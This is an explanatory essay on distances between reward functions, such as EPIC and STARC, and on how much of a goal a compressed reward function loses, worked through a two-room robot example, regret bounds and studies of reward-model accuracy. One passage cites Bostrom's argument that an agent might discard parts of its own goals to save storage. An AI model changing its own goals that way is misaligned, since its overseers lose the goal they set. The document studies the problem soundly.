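# Distances between reward functions as measures of what a compressed goal loses

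## Goals as reward functions and the loss from approximating them

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to every step an agent takes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize the total of these numbers, the reward function is the formal statement of the goal. For a realistic task, it may be too long to store or write out, or the agent may know it only from a limited set of examples. The agent then works from a shorter substitute, and distances between reward functions are meant to measure how much of the goal is lost. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several such distances, chiefly EPIC, DARD and STARC, which compare two reward functions by the behaviour that scores well under each.

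### A robot in two rooms

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function τ giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', a starting distribution over states, a discount γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s, a, s'). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

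Suppose a household robot has two states, the charging dock and the kitchen, and two actions, stay and move. Both actions always succeed, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The robot starts on the dock. Each step it stays in the kitchen earns 2 because it cleans there, each move between rooms earns −1 because it drains the battery, and each step it stays on the dock earns 0. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 0.9 times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much, and so on.

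A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return, J, is the average discounted sum of the rewards it produces. If the robot goes to the kitchen and stays there, it loses 1 at the first step and gains 2 at every later one, so J = −1 + 2(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −1 + 18 = 17. If it never leaves the dock, J = 0. If it moves back and forth between the rooms for ever, it loses 1 at every step, so J = −10. No policy has an expected return above 17 or below −10. The value range is the difference between these two returns, 27.

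### Behaviour as a point, reward as a direction

An occupancy measure describes a policy by how often the robot makes each transition, counting later occasions for less. For a policy π, the entry for the transition (s, a, s') is

η(s, a, s') = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the robot is in s at time t, does a, and arrives in s').

| Policy | Stay on dock | Leave dock | Clean kitchen | Leave kitchen | Expected return |
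|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave the dock | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the kitchen and clean | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| Shuttle between the rooms | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | −10 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Some papers, such as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiply the entries by 1 − γ so that each row adds up to 1, which changes only the scale.

The expected return is the dot product J(π) = η · R, which multiplies each entry of η by the reward for that transition and adds up the products. For the cleaning policy, this gives 1 × (−1) + 9 × 2 = 17. The formula works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the rewards can be grouped by transition instead of by time. The environment's dynamics affect the return only through η, and R enters only as a list of weights.

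*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the occupancy measures of all policies in a finite MDP fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, whose corners come from deterministic policies. Its dimension is |S|(|A| − 1). For the robot that is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, and the polytope is a triangle with the three rows of the table as its corners. (There are four deterministic policies, but two of them never leave the dock and so have the same occupancy measure.) The occupancy measure of a policy that acts partly at random is a point in the triangle.

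A reward function is then an arrow across this space, and policies rank by how far along the arrow their points lie. The best policy is at the corner furthest in the arrow's direction. Turning the arrow slightly usually leaves the same corner furthest, but turning it far enough makes a different corner the furthest. Stretching the arrow doesn't change the ranking, and some of its components don't affect the ranking either. The robot's reward function has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries, four of them for impossible transitions such as staying on the dock and arriving in the kitchen. Every occupancy measure is zero for those transitions, so their four entries don't affect J.

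### Why an agent would use a shorter goal

A robot that tracks twenty yes-or-no facts about a flat has about a million states. With five actions, a full table of rewards for its transitions has about 5.5 trillion entries, too many to store easily. Most such tables have patterns that allow a shorter description, but even that may not be short enough.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) observes that complex motivations place heavy demands on memory, and he lists the storage they require among the reasons an agent might have for changing its own goals. If keeping part of a utility function takes a lot of storage compared with the chance that this part will ever affect a decision, the agent has reason to discard it. An agent following this reasoning would also need to know how much it would lose when the discarded part does matter.

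Designers may also not know how to write down the reward function they want. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, which introduced EPIC, that even putting a peg into a hole from camera images requires a reward function that people usually have to learn from data, and that for tasks involving other humans, users may be unable to work out their own reward function by introspection. Learning from data is limited too, because a hundred yes-or-no comparisons carry at most a hundred bits about what the owner wants. A program that infers a reward function from them can get no more information than that, beyond its starting assumptions.

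Here, a compressed goal is a reward function that the agent uses in place of the true one and that has a shorter description. For the robot, one compressed goal ignores the battery and keeps only "2 for each step of cleaning". The returns of the three corner policies change from 0, 17 and −10 to 0, 18 and 0. Going to the kitchen to clean is still best, so a robot that finds the best policy loses nothing. But sitting on the dock and shuttling pointlessly now tie, although their true returns differ by 10. Whether that counts as a loss depends on how we define loss.

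### Regret

A one-off choice is the simplest case. Suppose the robot has time for one errand: watering the plants, washing the dishes or polishing the silver. Their true values are 10, 7 and 0. A policy is a set of three probabilities, one for each errand, and the value range is 10.

The first compressed goal uses one bit for each errand: plants 1, dishes 1, silver 0. It gives the robot no reason to choose plants over dishes. If the robot washes the dishes, it earns 7 instead of a possible 10. The regret is 3, and the relative regret, which is the regret divided by the value range, is 0.3.

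If policy π₂ scores at least as high as policy π₁ under the compressed goal, an agent guided by that goal could give up π₁ for π₂. The regret is J(π₁) − J(π₂), where J is computed from the true reward function, and the worst-case regret is the largest such loss over all such pairs. When π₁ is the best policy under the true reward function and π₂ is the best under the compressed goal, the regret is the loss from fully optimising the compressed goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a closely related quantity called the "suboptimality gap", which is zero exactly when an occupancy measure is optimal for the given reward.

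Comparing all pairs matters because a compressed goal can get the best errand right and still misorder the others. Suppose the second compressed goal assigns plants 1, silver 0.5 and dishes 0. Its best errand is the right one, so full optimisation loses nothing as long as all three are available. Gleave and colleagues describe the same pattern with a user who ranks three states A, B, C and an agent that learns the order A, C, B. The agent behaves well until A is out of reach, and then it goes to C instead of B. Here, if a neighbour has already watered the plants, the robot polishes the silver and gets none of the 7 still available.

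Taking the worst case over pairs reveals the fault without changing the options. Tossing a coin between plants and dishes scores 0.5 under the second goal, as does polishing the silver, but the coin toss is truly worth 8.5 and polishing is worth nothing. Switching from the coin toss to polishing therefore loses 8.5 in true value, a relative regret of 0.85, and no other pair loses more. This standard is strict, since a robot that always reached its optimum would never make that switch. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses it, but acknowledges that it is a fairly strong definition and that a weaker one might permit more lenient distances. The strict standard has the advantage of also covering agents that only partly optimise.

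A regret of 3 means little on its own, because restating the owner's values in units a hundred times smaller turns it into 300. Dividing by the value range removes this dependence on units. Dividing by the best achievable return would too, but the result would then change if the owner added a constant to the value of every errand. Adding 100, for example, gives 110, 107 and 100. The robot's problem is the same, but washing the dishes now appears to lose 3 out of 110, under 3%, although the robot still gives up three tenths of what its choice could affect. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that a loss barely smaller than the value range is large, however big the reward numbers are. If the range is zero, all policies are equally good, so the loss is zero.

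### Distortion measures

Lossy compression accepts some error in exchange for a shorter message, so it requires a definition of error. Claude Shannon's 1959 paper *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* uses a table that gives the penalty for reproducing symbol i as symbol j. Such a rule is a distortion measure, which assigns a non-negative number to how bad it is to use a given approximation in place of the original. The rate-distortion function, which is the least number of bits that keeps the average distortion within a limit, can be defined only after this measure is chosen. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains that more bits permit less distortion under any such measure. The theory therefore works equally well with a bad measure and can't be used to detect one.

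Image compression provides an example of a bad rule for measuring loss. Engineers have long scored images by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels in two images. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways. Six versions, including a contrast stretch, a blur, added noise and heavy JPEG compression, had nearly the same error, between 306 and 313, but plainly differed in quality. Shifting the picture slightly to the right gave an error of 871, though a viewer would hardly notice any loss. An encoder built to minimise this error would therefore do more to avoid the harmless shift than to avoid the blur.

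For goals, the difference between two lists of rewards corresponds to pixel error, and lost return corresponds to visible damage. The theory does not require measuring distortion by the difference in rewards. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) points out that a distortion measure need not compare an original with a reconstruction. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) study agents with too little time to learn everything about their environment. They build on a distortion measure that is a regret, the expected reward lost by taking a given action instead of the best one. Their own algorithm uses the square of that loss.

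Worst-case regret could measure what a compressed goal loses, but computing it requires searching over pairs of policies. A common shortcut is to train a policy on the substitute goal and observe its behavior. Gleave and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and cannot distinguish a bad goal from bad training. A distance computed directly from the two reward functions would avoid the training, but it would need to put an upper bound on regret.

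### Pseudometrics and repeated compression

The distances in this literature are mostly pseudometrics. A pseudometric d is never negative, gives d(x, x) = 0, is symmetric (d(x, y) = d(y, x)), and obeys the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A metric must also give any two distinct objects a positive distance. This extra condition is unsuitable for goals, because different reward functions can rank every policy alike. The errand values 10, 7, 0 and 1000, 700, 0 do so, and replacing one with the other loses nothing. If the distance between them is zero, the designer can store whichever has the shorter description.

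A simple pseudometric for one-off choices rescales each set of values so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1, then takes the largest gap on any outcome. The true errand values become 1, 0.7 and 0. Suppose a designer rounds them to the nearest half, giving 1, 0.5, 0, at distance 0.2. An engineer short of memory then rounds again to one bit each, giving 1, 0, 0, at distance 0.5 from the designer's version. By the triangle inequality, the engineer's version is at most 0.7 from the true values, and nobody has to go back to the original to work this out. The actual distance is also 0.7. If the engineer had rounded up instead, to 1, 1, 0, the two errors would have partly cancelled, leaving a distance of 0.3. Gleave and colleagues use the same inequality when the true reward function is hard to evaluate. They build one proxy within ε of it, measure each candidate's distance from the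 proxy, and add ε to get an upper bound on the candidate's distance from the true reward function.

This little distance also bounds regret. Write u for the rescaled true values, v for the rescaled compressed ones and δ for the distance between them. Under any policy the expected values of u and v differ by at most δ. If π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under v, then

u(π₁) ≤ v(π₁) + δ ≤ v(π₂) + δ ≤ u(π₂) + 2δ,

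and the relative regret is at most 2δ. For the first compressed goal δ is 0.3, so the bound is 0.6 against a true worst case of 0.3.

The proof works because each number in the list is the value of an outcome the robot can choose directly. In the two-room flat, the numbers are rewards for transitions, and a return adds up many of them. Setting the reward for one impossible transition to a million changes no return, but the rescaling then shrinks every other entry almost to zero. A distance for sequential tasks has to ignore such differences and still register the ones that change behaviour. The next question is which distances bound regret.

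## Why comparing parameters or raw outputs misleads

A designer who stores a goal as a neural network can quickly compare a compressed copy with the original by subtracting the copy's weights or rewards from the original's. Either method can give a large distance when the copy has lost none of the goal and a tiny one when it has lost all of it.

### Distance between parameters

A small network could compute the household robot's reward from the cleaning done in a step and the battery charge used, with two hidden ReLU units. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The first unit has weight 1 on cleaning and 0 on battery use, and its output is multiplied by 2 in the reward. The second has weight 0 on cleaning and 1 on battery use, and its output is multiplied by −1. The reward is therefore 2 for each unit of cleaning minus 1 for each unit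 of charge.

Listed unit by unit, the weights are (1, 0, 2, 0, 1, −1). Swapping the two units changes the list to (0, 1, −1, 1, 0, 2) but leaves the rewards exactly the same. The straight-line distance between the two lists is √22, about 4.7. A network with all its weights at zero is closer to the original, at √7, about 2.6, even though it rates every policy the same.

Larger networks have many more such duplicates. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! equivalent orderings for a layer of d hidden units, so ten units allow 3,628,800. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 also leaves every output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes similar freedoms in the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind most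 language models. These duplicates matter most when comparing networks trained separately, because rounding the weights of a single network keeps its units in order.

Rounding can cause the opposite failure, in which a small parameter distance comes with a large loss. Suppose a network scores each of the last section's three errands with one hidden unit, and computes the true values of 10 for plants, 7 for dishes and 0 for silver. The silver unit has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1,000. If rounding changes the incoming weight to 0.011, silver scores 11. The parameter distance is only 0.011, but a robot that optimises the new network polishes the silver and loses the whole value range.

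Real networks also differ in how much a single weight matters. *Super weights* are a few individual weights that are critical to a model's performance. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that the language model OLMo-1B has them, and its largest weights are about 0.83. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, yet setting them to zero did no harm. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and how that effect relates to regret is a separate question.

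### Distance between lists of rewards

Comparing outputs avoids the problem of duplicate networks. The usual measure is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding rewards. In the two-room flat, the robot's reward function R assigns 0, −1, 2 and −1 to the possible transitions. With zeros for the impossible ones, R has length √6, about 2.45.

Replacing R with 100R leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and loses nothing, yet the L2 distance between them is 99 × 2.45, or about 242. The distance between 0.001R and −0.001R is only about 0.005, but they rank policies in opposite orders. The best policy under −0.001R, shuttling between the rooms forever, is the worst under 0.001R, so the relative regret is 1. Skalse and colleagues give both cases in general form, and *A general framework for reward function distances* raises the first as a reason to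 look beyond L2.

Dividing each reward function by its own length before comparing them fixes both cases. The distance from R to 100R becomes 0, and the distance from R to −R becomes 2, the largest possible. To measure how much this helps, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions, and correlated each distance with the regret from optimising one member of a pair in place of the other. The correlation was 0.304 for the raw L2 distance, 0.296 for the sum of absolute differences, and 0.333 for the largest single difference. Dividing by length first raised the L2 figure to 0.618, and a STARC distance, which makes further corrections, reached 0.856.

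The raw distances did badly partly because of how the researchers built the test. They multiplied most of the reward functions by a random factor of up to 10 and added potential shaping to half of them. Potential shaping doesn't change any preference between policies. Raw L2 might do better on reward functions that all came from one source on one scale, but a designer would have to know beforehand that they did.

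### Average error and one bad outcome

Errors in a goal are often rare, so the average error can look reassuringly small. Suppose a robot can choose any one of 1,000 outcomes. One outcome, X, has a true utility of 0, and the true utilities of the other 999 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A compressed goal gives the exact utility of those 999 but values X at 1.01.

The only error is 1.01, so the mean absolute error is 1.01/1,000, about 0.001, and the root-mean-square error is 1.01/√1,000, about 0.032. The Pearson correlation, which ignores any constant shift or positive rescaling, is about 0.994. But X now has the highest score, so a robot that optimises this goal picks X and gets 0 when it could have had 1.

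By contrast, a goal that rounds every true utility to the nearest fifth gets almost all of its values slightly wrong, and it scores worse on every average.

| Compressed goal | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Lost by optimising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact except for X | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.994 | 99.8% | 1 |
| Rounded to the nearest fifth | 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.98 | 82% | at most 0.1 |

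Rounding loses so little reward because the robot still chooses among outcomes whose true value is at least 0.9. It never reverses the order of a pair, and the 18% of pairs whose order it doesn't preserve become ties.

An average gives X a weight of one in a thousand, while an optimiser picks whichever outcome scores highest. An error that raises an outcome's score therefore makes the optimiser more likely to pick it, and one that lowers the score usually makes that less likely. If the compressed goal had instead valued an outcome worth 0.5 at −0.51, the mean absolute error would be the same and full optimisation would lose nothing.

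An average error can also be large when nothing has been lost. Adding 5 to all 1,000 utilities gives a mean absolute error of 5 but changes no choice. Correlation is unaffected by the added constant, but it fails in sequential tasks. If the robot's reward function assigns 100 to one impossible transition, its correlation with the original over all eight entries falls to about 0.03, even though every policy earns the same reward as before.

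Gleave and colleagues tested a distance based on the correlation between total returns under two reward functions over a sample of episodes. In their task, a point has to travel round a maze wall to a target. They compared the true reward function with one they named Mirage, which matches it everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where Mirage gives more reward than it does at the target. On episodes from an expert that went straight to the target, the distance was below 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet policies trained on Mirage got a true return of about −30, against about −5 for policies trained on the true reward. When the researchers mixed in random exploration, which sometimes reached the spot, the distance rose to 0.166. This distance can therefore reveal the difference between the two reward functions only if some of the sampled episodes reach the spot where they differ.

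### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers of language models usually judge a reward model by its accuracy. They hold back some human comparisons between pairs of answers from training, then count how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. This is also an average over the answers in the test set. In the table above, the ruinous goal orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. A test on a random sample of 100 outcomes would miss X nine times in ten, in which case it would find no error. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards high-scoring answers that may be rare in the test set.

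Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models from the same base, corrupting a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true goal, and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. The rank correlation between accuracy and the optimised policy's performance was 0.75 under best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. It was 0.61 under PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret.

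Wen and colleagues also found that, for PPO, accuracy predicted performance better when the test set compared highly ranked answers with middling ones, while for best-of-n, comparing middling answers with poor ones worked better. They attribute this to PPO's stronger optimisation, which pushes the policy further up the ranking, so errors near the top matter more.

Other experiments give mixed results on how far accuracy can be trusted. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of this kind, strongly predict how well reward models do in best-of-n sampling. For training, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They tried several versions of accuracy, including some that did not penalise errors unlikely to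 do harm. No version had a correlation above 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and some correlations were negative. Both training studies used a reward model as the true reward, so neither shows directly how well accuracy predicts what people want. Still, these results together suggest that accuracy is a fair guide for choosing among a few answers but a poor one for harder optimisation.

Accuracy can also understate how much compression changes a model, because new errors and corrections offset each other. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, rounded the weights of eight reward models to 4 bits. In one model, accuracy on 2,985 comparisons fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%, although 119 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Across all the models and rounding schemes, between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024)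 reports the same pattern in compressed language models and argues for measuring both their accuracy and their distance from the original models.

Counting changed decisions doesn't measure regret either. In Shewale and colleagues' tests, at least 89% of the changes were between two answers that the original model scored almost equally, within twice the typical disturbance from rounding. If the original model is the true goal, such a change loses little. When a compressed model chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, its choice differed from the original's on 15% to 66% of problems, but the final answer differed on only 3% to 10%. Rounding did more damage when the tests included wrong answers written to be persuasive. One rounding scheme caused 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones in the models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Another scheme had the opposite effect on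 a second family of models.

### Training a policy and watching it

The shortcut mentioned in the last section, training a policy on the compressed goal and watching what it does, is called the rollout method. If the training finds the best policy for the compressed goal, scoring that policy by the true goal gives the exact loss from full optimisation in the training environment. This would expose outcome X immediately. Wen, Gleave, Skalse and their colleagues all judge other measures against it.

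Testing a reward model by training a policy on it has drawbacks besides the resources it takes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the training is noisy and the result may depend on the choice of algorithm, network and computing budget. Someone also has to score the trained policy's behaviour. When the true reward function is unknown, that usually means asking for human approval. The reward model was trained on human approval too, so the test tends to repeat the mistakes of the training. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that neither a reward model's accuracy nor a robot's success rate after training shows whether the robot has learned to act on the wrong object.

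The maze experiment shows how easily a tester using this method can confuse a bad goal with bad training. Gleave and colleagues also used an algorithm in that experiment that learns a reward function and a policy together. Its policy had a true return of −5.4, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. A new policy trained on the same learned reward got only −27.3, so the tester's judgment of this reward function depends on which policy they evaluate.

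A good goal can also fail the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy initially produces, however accurately it ranks them. Training on a wrong goal can even be faster than training on the right one. Shang and colleagues simulated a choice in which the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre but initially more likely one 0.8, and the rest −1. Training on these true values stalled at the mediocre answer, while training on a false goal that scored the mediocre answer at −1 led straight to the best one. A tester who stopped both runs early would have preferred the false goal.

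Better training would remove these confusions, but the result would still hold for only one environment. For example, the goal from the last section, which ranks A, C, B when the true order is A, B, C, passes as long as A is reachable.

Gleave and colleagues give a subtler example, in which nothing becomes unavailable. Two reward functions on a 3 × 3 grid, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, the best policy under Cliff takes a longer route, with a penalty of 1, to avoid risking a fall with a penalty of 4. Training on a dry floor can't distinguish the two reward functions. Testing in several environments helps, but it multiplies the work and covers only the environments that someone thought to try.

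### A bound from the largest error

One simple measure, the largest difference in reward on any transition, does bound regret. If the true reward function R₁ and the compressed one R₂ differ by at most ε on every transition, the regret defined in the last section is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The proof combines two lemmas from Skalse and colleagues.

First, fix any policy π. At time t, the expected rewards under R₁ and R₂ differ by at most ε, and discounting multiplies that difference by γᵗ. Adding up over time gives

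|J₁(π) − J₂(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The rest follows the proof for the errands in the last section, with ε/(1 − γ) in place of δ. If J₂(π₁) ≤ J₂(π₂), then

J₁(π₁) ≤ J₂(π₁) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J₂(π₂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J₁(π₂) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

Subtracting J₁(π₂) from both ends completes the proof. It covers every pair of policies and every environment with the same discount.

With γ = 0.99 the bound is 200ε. Suppose the robot in the two-room flat uses this discount and ignores its battery. Leaving out the battery changes rewards by at most 1, so the regret is at most 200, compared with a value range of 297. The bound is only twice the true worst case of 100, which is the loss from shuttling forever when the robot could have stayed on the dock.

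The factor of 2 can't be improved in general. If a robot has one state and two actions with true rewards 2ε and 0, and a compressed goal gives both actions ε, then no reward is wrong by more than ε. Both actions are equally good under the compressed goal, so a robot optimizing it may always take the second action instead of the first, which loses exactly 2ε/(1 − γ) in true value. However small ε is, this loss is the whole gap in true value between the best and worst policies.

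So a small ε is informative only when compared with the value range. Suppose a robot earns 1 once, on finishing a job, and 0 at every other step. Its value range is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.005 per step gives a bound of 1 on the loss, which is no lower than the largest loss possible. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, ε has to be 0.0005 or less. The designer would also have to check every transition, since a sample can miss the one that matters, as it can with X.

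Even then, the bound counts differences that do no harm. Adding 5 to every reward raises every return by 500 and changes no preference, but the bound becomes 1,000. Comparing the robot's R with 100R gives a largest difference of 198 and a bound of 39,600, even though the true regret is zero. Dividing the bound by the value range gives a score that never understates regret as a share of that range, but the score can be high even when the compressed goal loses nothing.

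The proof uses R₂ only to decide which of two policies scores higher, so the designer may replace R₂ with any reward function that ranks all policies the same way and measure ε from that one instead. For 100R, the obvious replacement is R, and the bound falls from 39,600 to zero. To do this in general, the designer has to know which reward functions rank all policies alike.

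## When two different reward functions express the same goal

Positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution leave a reward function's ranking of policies intact, as long as the environment and the discount stay the same. Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no other kind of change does. A designer can use these changes to find a shorter version of the same goal.

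Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive number.

### Potential shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping, which adds hints to a reward function without changing the task. The designer chooses any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s'. A robot gets a bonus when it enters a state with a high potential and loses that bonus when it leaves.

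Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels the same way, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. As T grows, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever path the robot takes. Policies don't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts all their expected returns by the same amount. If a task can end early, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) could make one ending more rewarding than another, so the designer has to set the potential to zero wherever the task ends.

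In the two-room flat with γ = 0.9, the most the robot can earn is 17 from the dock onwards and 20 from the kitchen onwards. Using these two numbers as the potentials gives a new reward function:

| Transition | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on dock | 0 | 0.9 × 17 − 17 = −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Leave dock | −1 | 0.9 × 20 − 17 = 1 | 0 |
| Clean kitchen | 2 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | 0 |
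| Leave kitchen | −1 | 0.9 × 17 − 20 = −4.7 | −5.7 |

Shaping lowers the return of each of the three corner policies by 17, the potential of the dock, from 0, 17 and −10 to −17, 0 and −27. The value range is still 27. The shaped version has two non-zero rewards instead of three. Yet the L2 distance between the two reward functions, over the four possible transitions, is about 5.5, more than twice the distance from the original to a reward function that is zero everywhere.

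Adding a constant to every reward is also a form of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. With γ = 0.99, adding 5 corresponds to a potential of −500, which is why it raised every return by 500 in the last section.

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare shaping to a conservative force in physics. The total reward from shaping, like the energy needed to move against such a force, depends on where a path starts and ends but not on the route. They also prove the converse: if a bounded reward function gives the same total along every infinite path from the same starting state, it consists entirely of potential shaping.

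### Next-state redistribution

Suppose that action a leads to state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and that the robot earns 2 for arriving in s₁ and 0 for arriving in s₂. Swapping the two rewards doesn't change any policy's expected return, because the robot can't control which state it reaches and action a earns 1 on average either way.

Next-state redistribution is any change that keeps this average the same for every state and action:

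Σ τ(s' | s, a) R₁(s, a, s') = Σ τ(s' | s, a) R₂(s, a, s'),

where both sums run over the next states s'. Redistribution can also set the rewards for impossible transitions to anything. In the two-room flat, where every action has a certain outcome, it can change nothing else.

### Why no other change works

Skalse and Abate's theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions and the robot can reach every state. Under these conditions, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) gives the proof, which first shows that the returns under one reward function must be a scaled and shifted copy of the returns under the other, and then counts dimensions.

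For the first part, take the best and worst policies under R₁. The return of any other policy π lies between theirs, so π ties with some mixture that behaves like the best policy with probability p and like the worst with probability 1 − p. In the flat, never leaving the dock returns 0. It ties with a mixture of cleaning, which returns 17, and shuttling, which returns −10, when p = 10/27, or about 0.37. If R₂ ranks all policies like R₁, then π must tie with the same mixture under R₂:

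J₂(π) = p J₂(best) + (1 − p) J₂(worst).

Since p increases linearly with J₁(π), we have J₂ = cJ₁ + k for some constants c > 0 and k. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a language model that gives one answer to each prompt.

This argument depends on policies that act partly at random. If cleaning returns 17 and shuttling returns −10, the three corner policies rank in the same order whether the dock returns 0 or −9. But a mixture of 30% cleaning and 70% shuttling returns −1.9, which is worse than the dock if the dock returns 0 and better if it returns −9.

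Scaling can account for c, and shaping can account for k. It remains to show that if two reward functions give every policy the same return, only shaping and redistribution can separate them. This is where the dimensions come in, meaning the numbers that a designer can vary independently:

- A reward function has |S||A||S| entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state.
- Redistribution can vary |S||A|(|S| − 1) numbers. For each state and action there are |S| rewards, and keeping their average fixed uses up one of them.
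- Shaping can vary |S| numbers, one potential for each state. No shaping other than zero is also a redistribution, so these add to the previous count without overlap.

Subtracting the dimensions of shaping and redistribution from the total leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The set of occupancy measures has the same number of dimensions, and each gives a direction in which changing the rewards would change the difference in return between some policies. Shaping and redistribution therefore account for all the directions that leave these differences unchanged.

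For the flat, the count is 8 − 4 − 2 = 2. Scaling changes only the arrow's length in this two-dimensional space, so the robot's goal depends only on the arrow's direction, which is a single angle. The robot with a million states and five actions has about 5.5 trillion rewards, but its preferences have only about 4.2 million dimensions. If the designer knows the environment exactly, fewer than one in a million of the numbers in the robot's table can affect what it should do.

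Skalse proves that a new reward function can't tie some policies that the original ranks differently without also reversing a preference, unless it rates every policy the same. If two reward functions each distinguish between some policies and their rankings differ, then they put some pair of policies in opposite orders.

The errands from the first section show why. Rounding the values of plants, dishes and silver from 10, 7 and 0 to 1, 1 and 0 creates a tie between plants and dishes, but it also reverses a preference. Under the original values, a 90% chance of watering the plants and a 10% chance of polishing the silver is worth 9, more than the 7 for the dishes. Under the rounded values, the gamble is worth 0.9 and the dishes are worth 1. So once a compressed goal goes beyond the three harmless changes, it reverses some preference or removes them all, and the designer needs a distance to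 tell how much value this could lose.

### Four meanings of "the same goal"

The theorem covers the ranking of all policies in one environment. A designer might need less than this, such as the same best policies, or more, such as agreement in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. There are four combinations:

| What two reward functions share | Changes that always preserve it | Does this cover every case? |
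|---|---|---|
| Best policies in one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Ranking of all policies in one environment | Scaling, shaping, redistribution | Yes |
| Best policies in every environment | Scaling, shaping | No, and a full description appears to be unknown |
| Ranking of all policies in every environment | Scaling, shaping | No, and a full description appears to be unknown |

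*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes a classical view in which two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same best policies in one environment. Under this view, a designer can choose any value for each state, set the average rewards of the best actions so that they achieve exactly that value, and make every other action fall short of it by any amount. Skalse proves that these are the only changes that keep the same set of best policies.

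Ignoring the robot's battery is a change of this kind. It keeps the same best policy but ranks the others differently.

Two reward functions that agree in one environment can also disagree when the environment changes. Suppose the robot chooses once between actions a and b, and then the episode ends. Action a leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. R₁ gives 2 for reaching s₁ and 0 for reaching s₂, while R₂ gives 0 for s₁ and 2 for s₂. Action b gives 0.5 under both. The expected reward of action a is 1 under either function, so R₁ and R₂ rank all policies the same way.

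Suppose the environment changes so that a always leads to s₁. Under R₁, a is worth 2 and b is still worth 0.5. Under R₂, a is worth 0, so a robot optimising R₂ chooses b. If R₁ is the true goal, the robot loses 1.5, which is the full value range.

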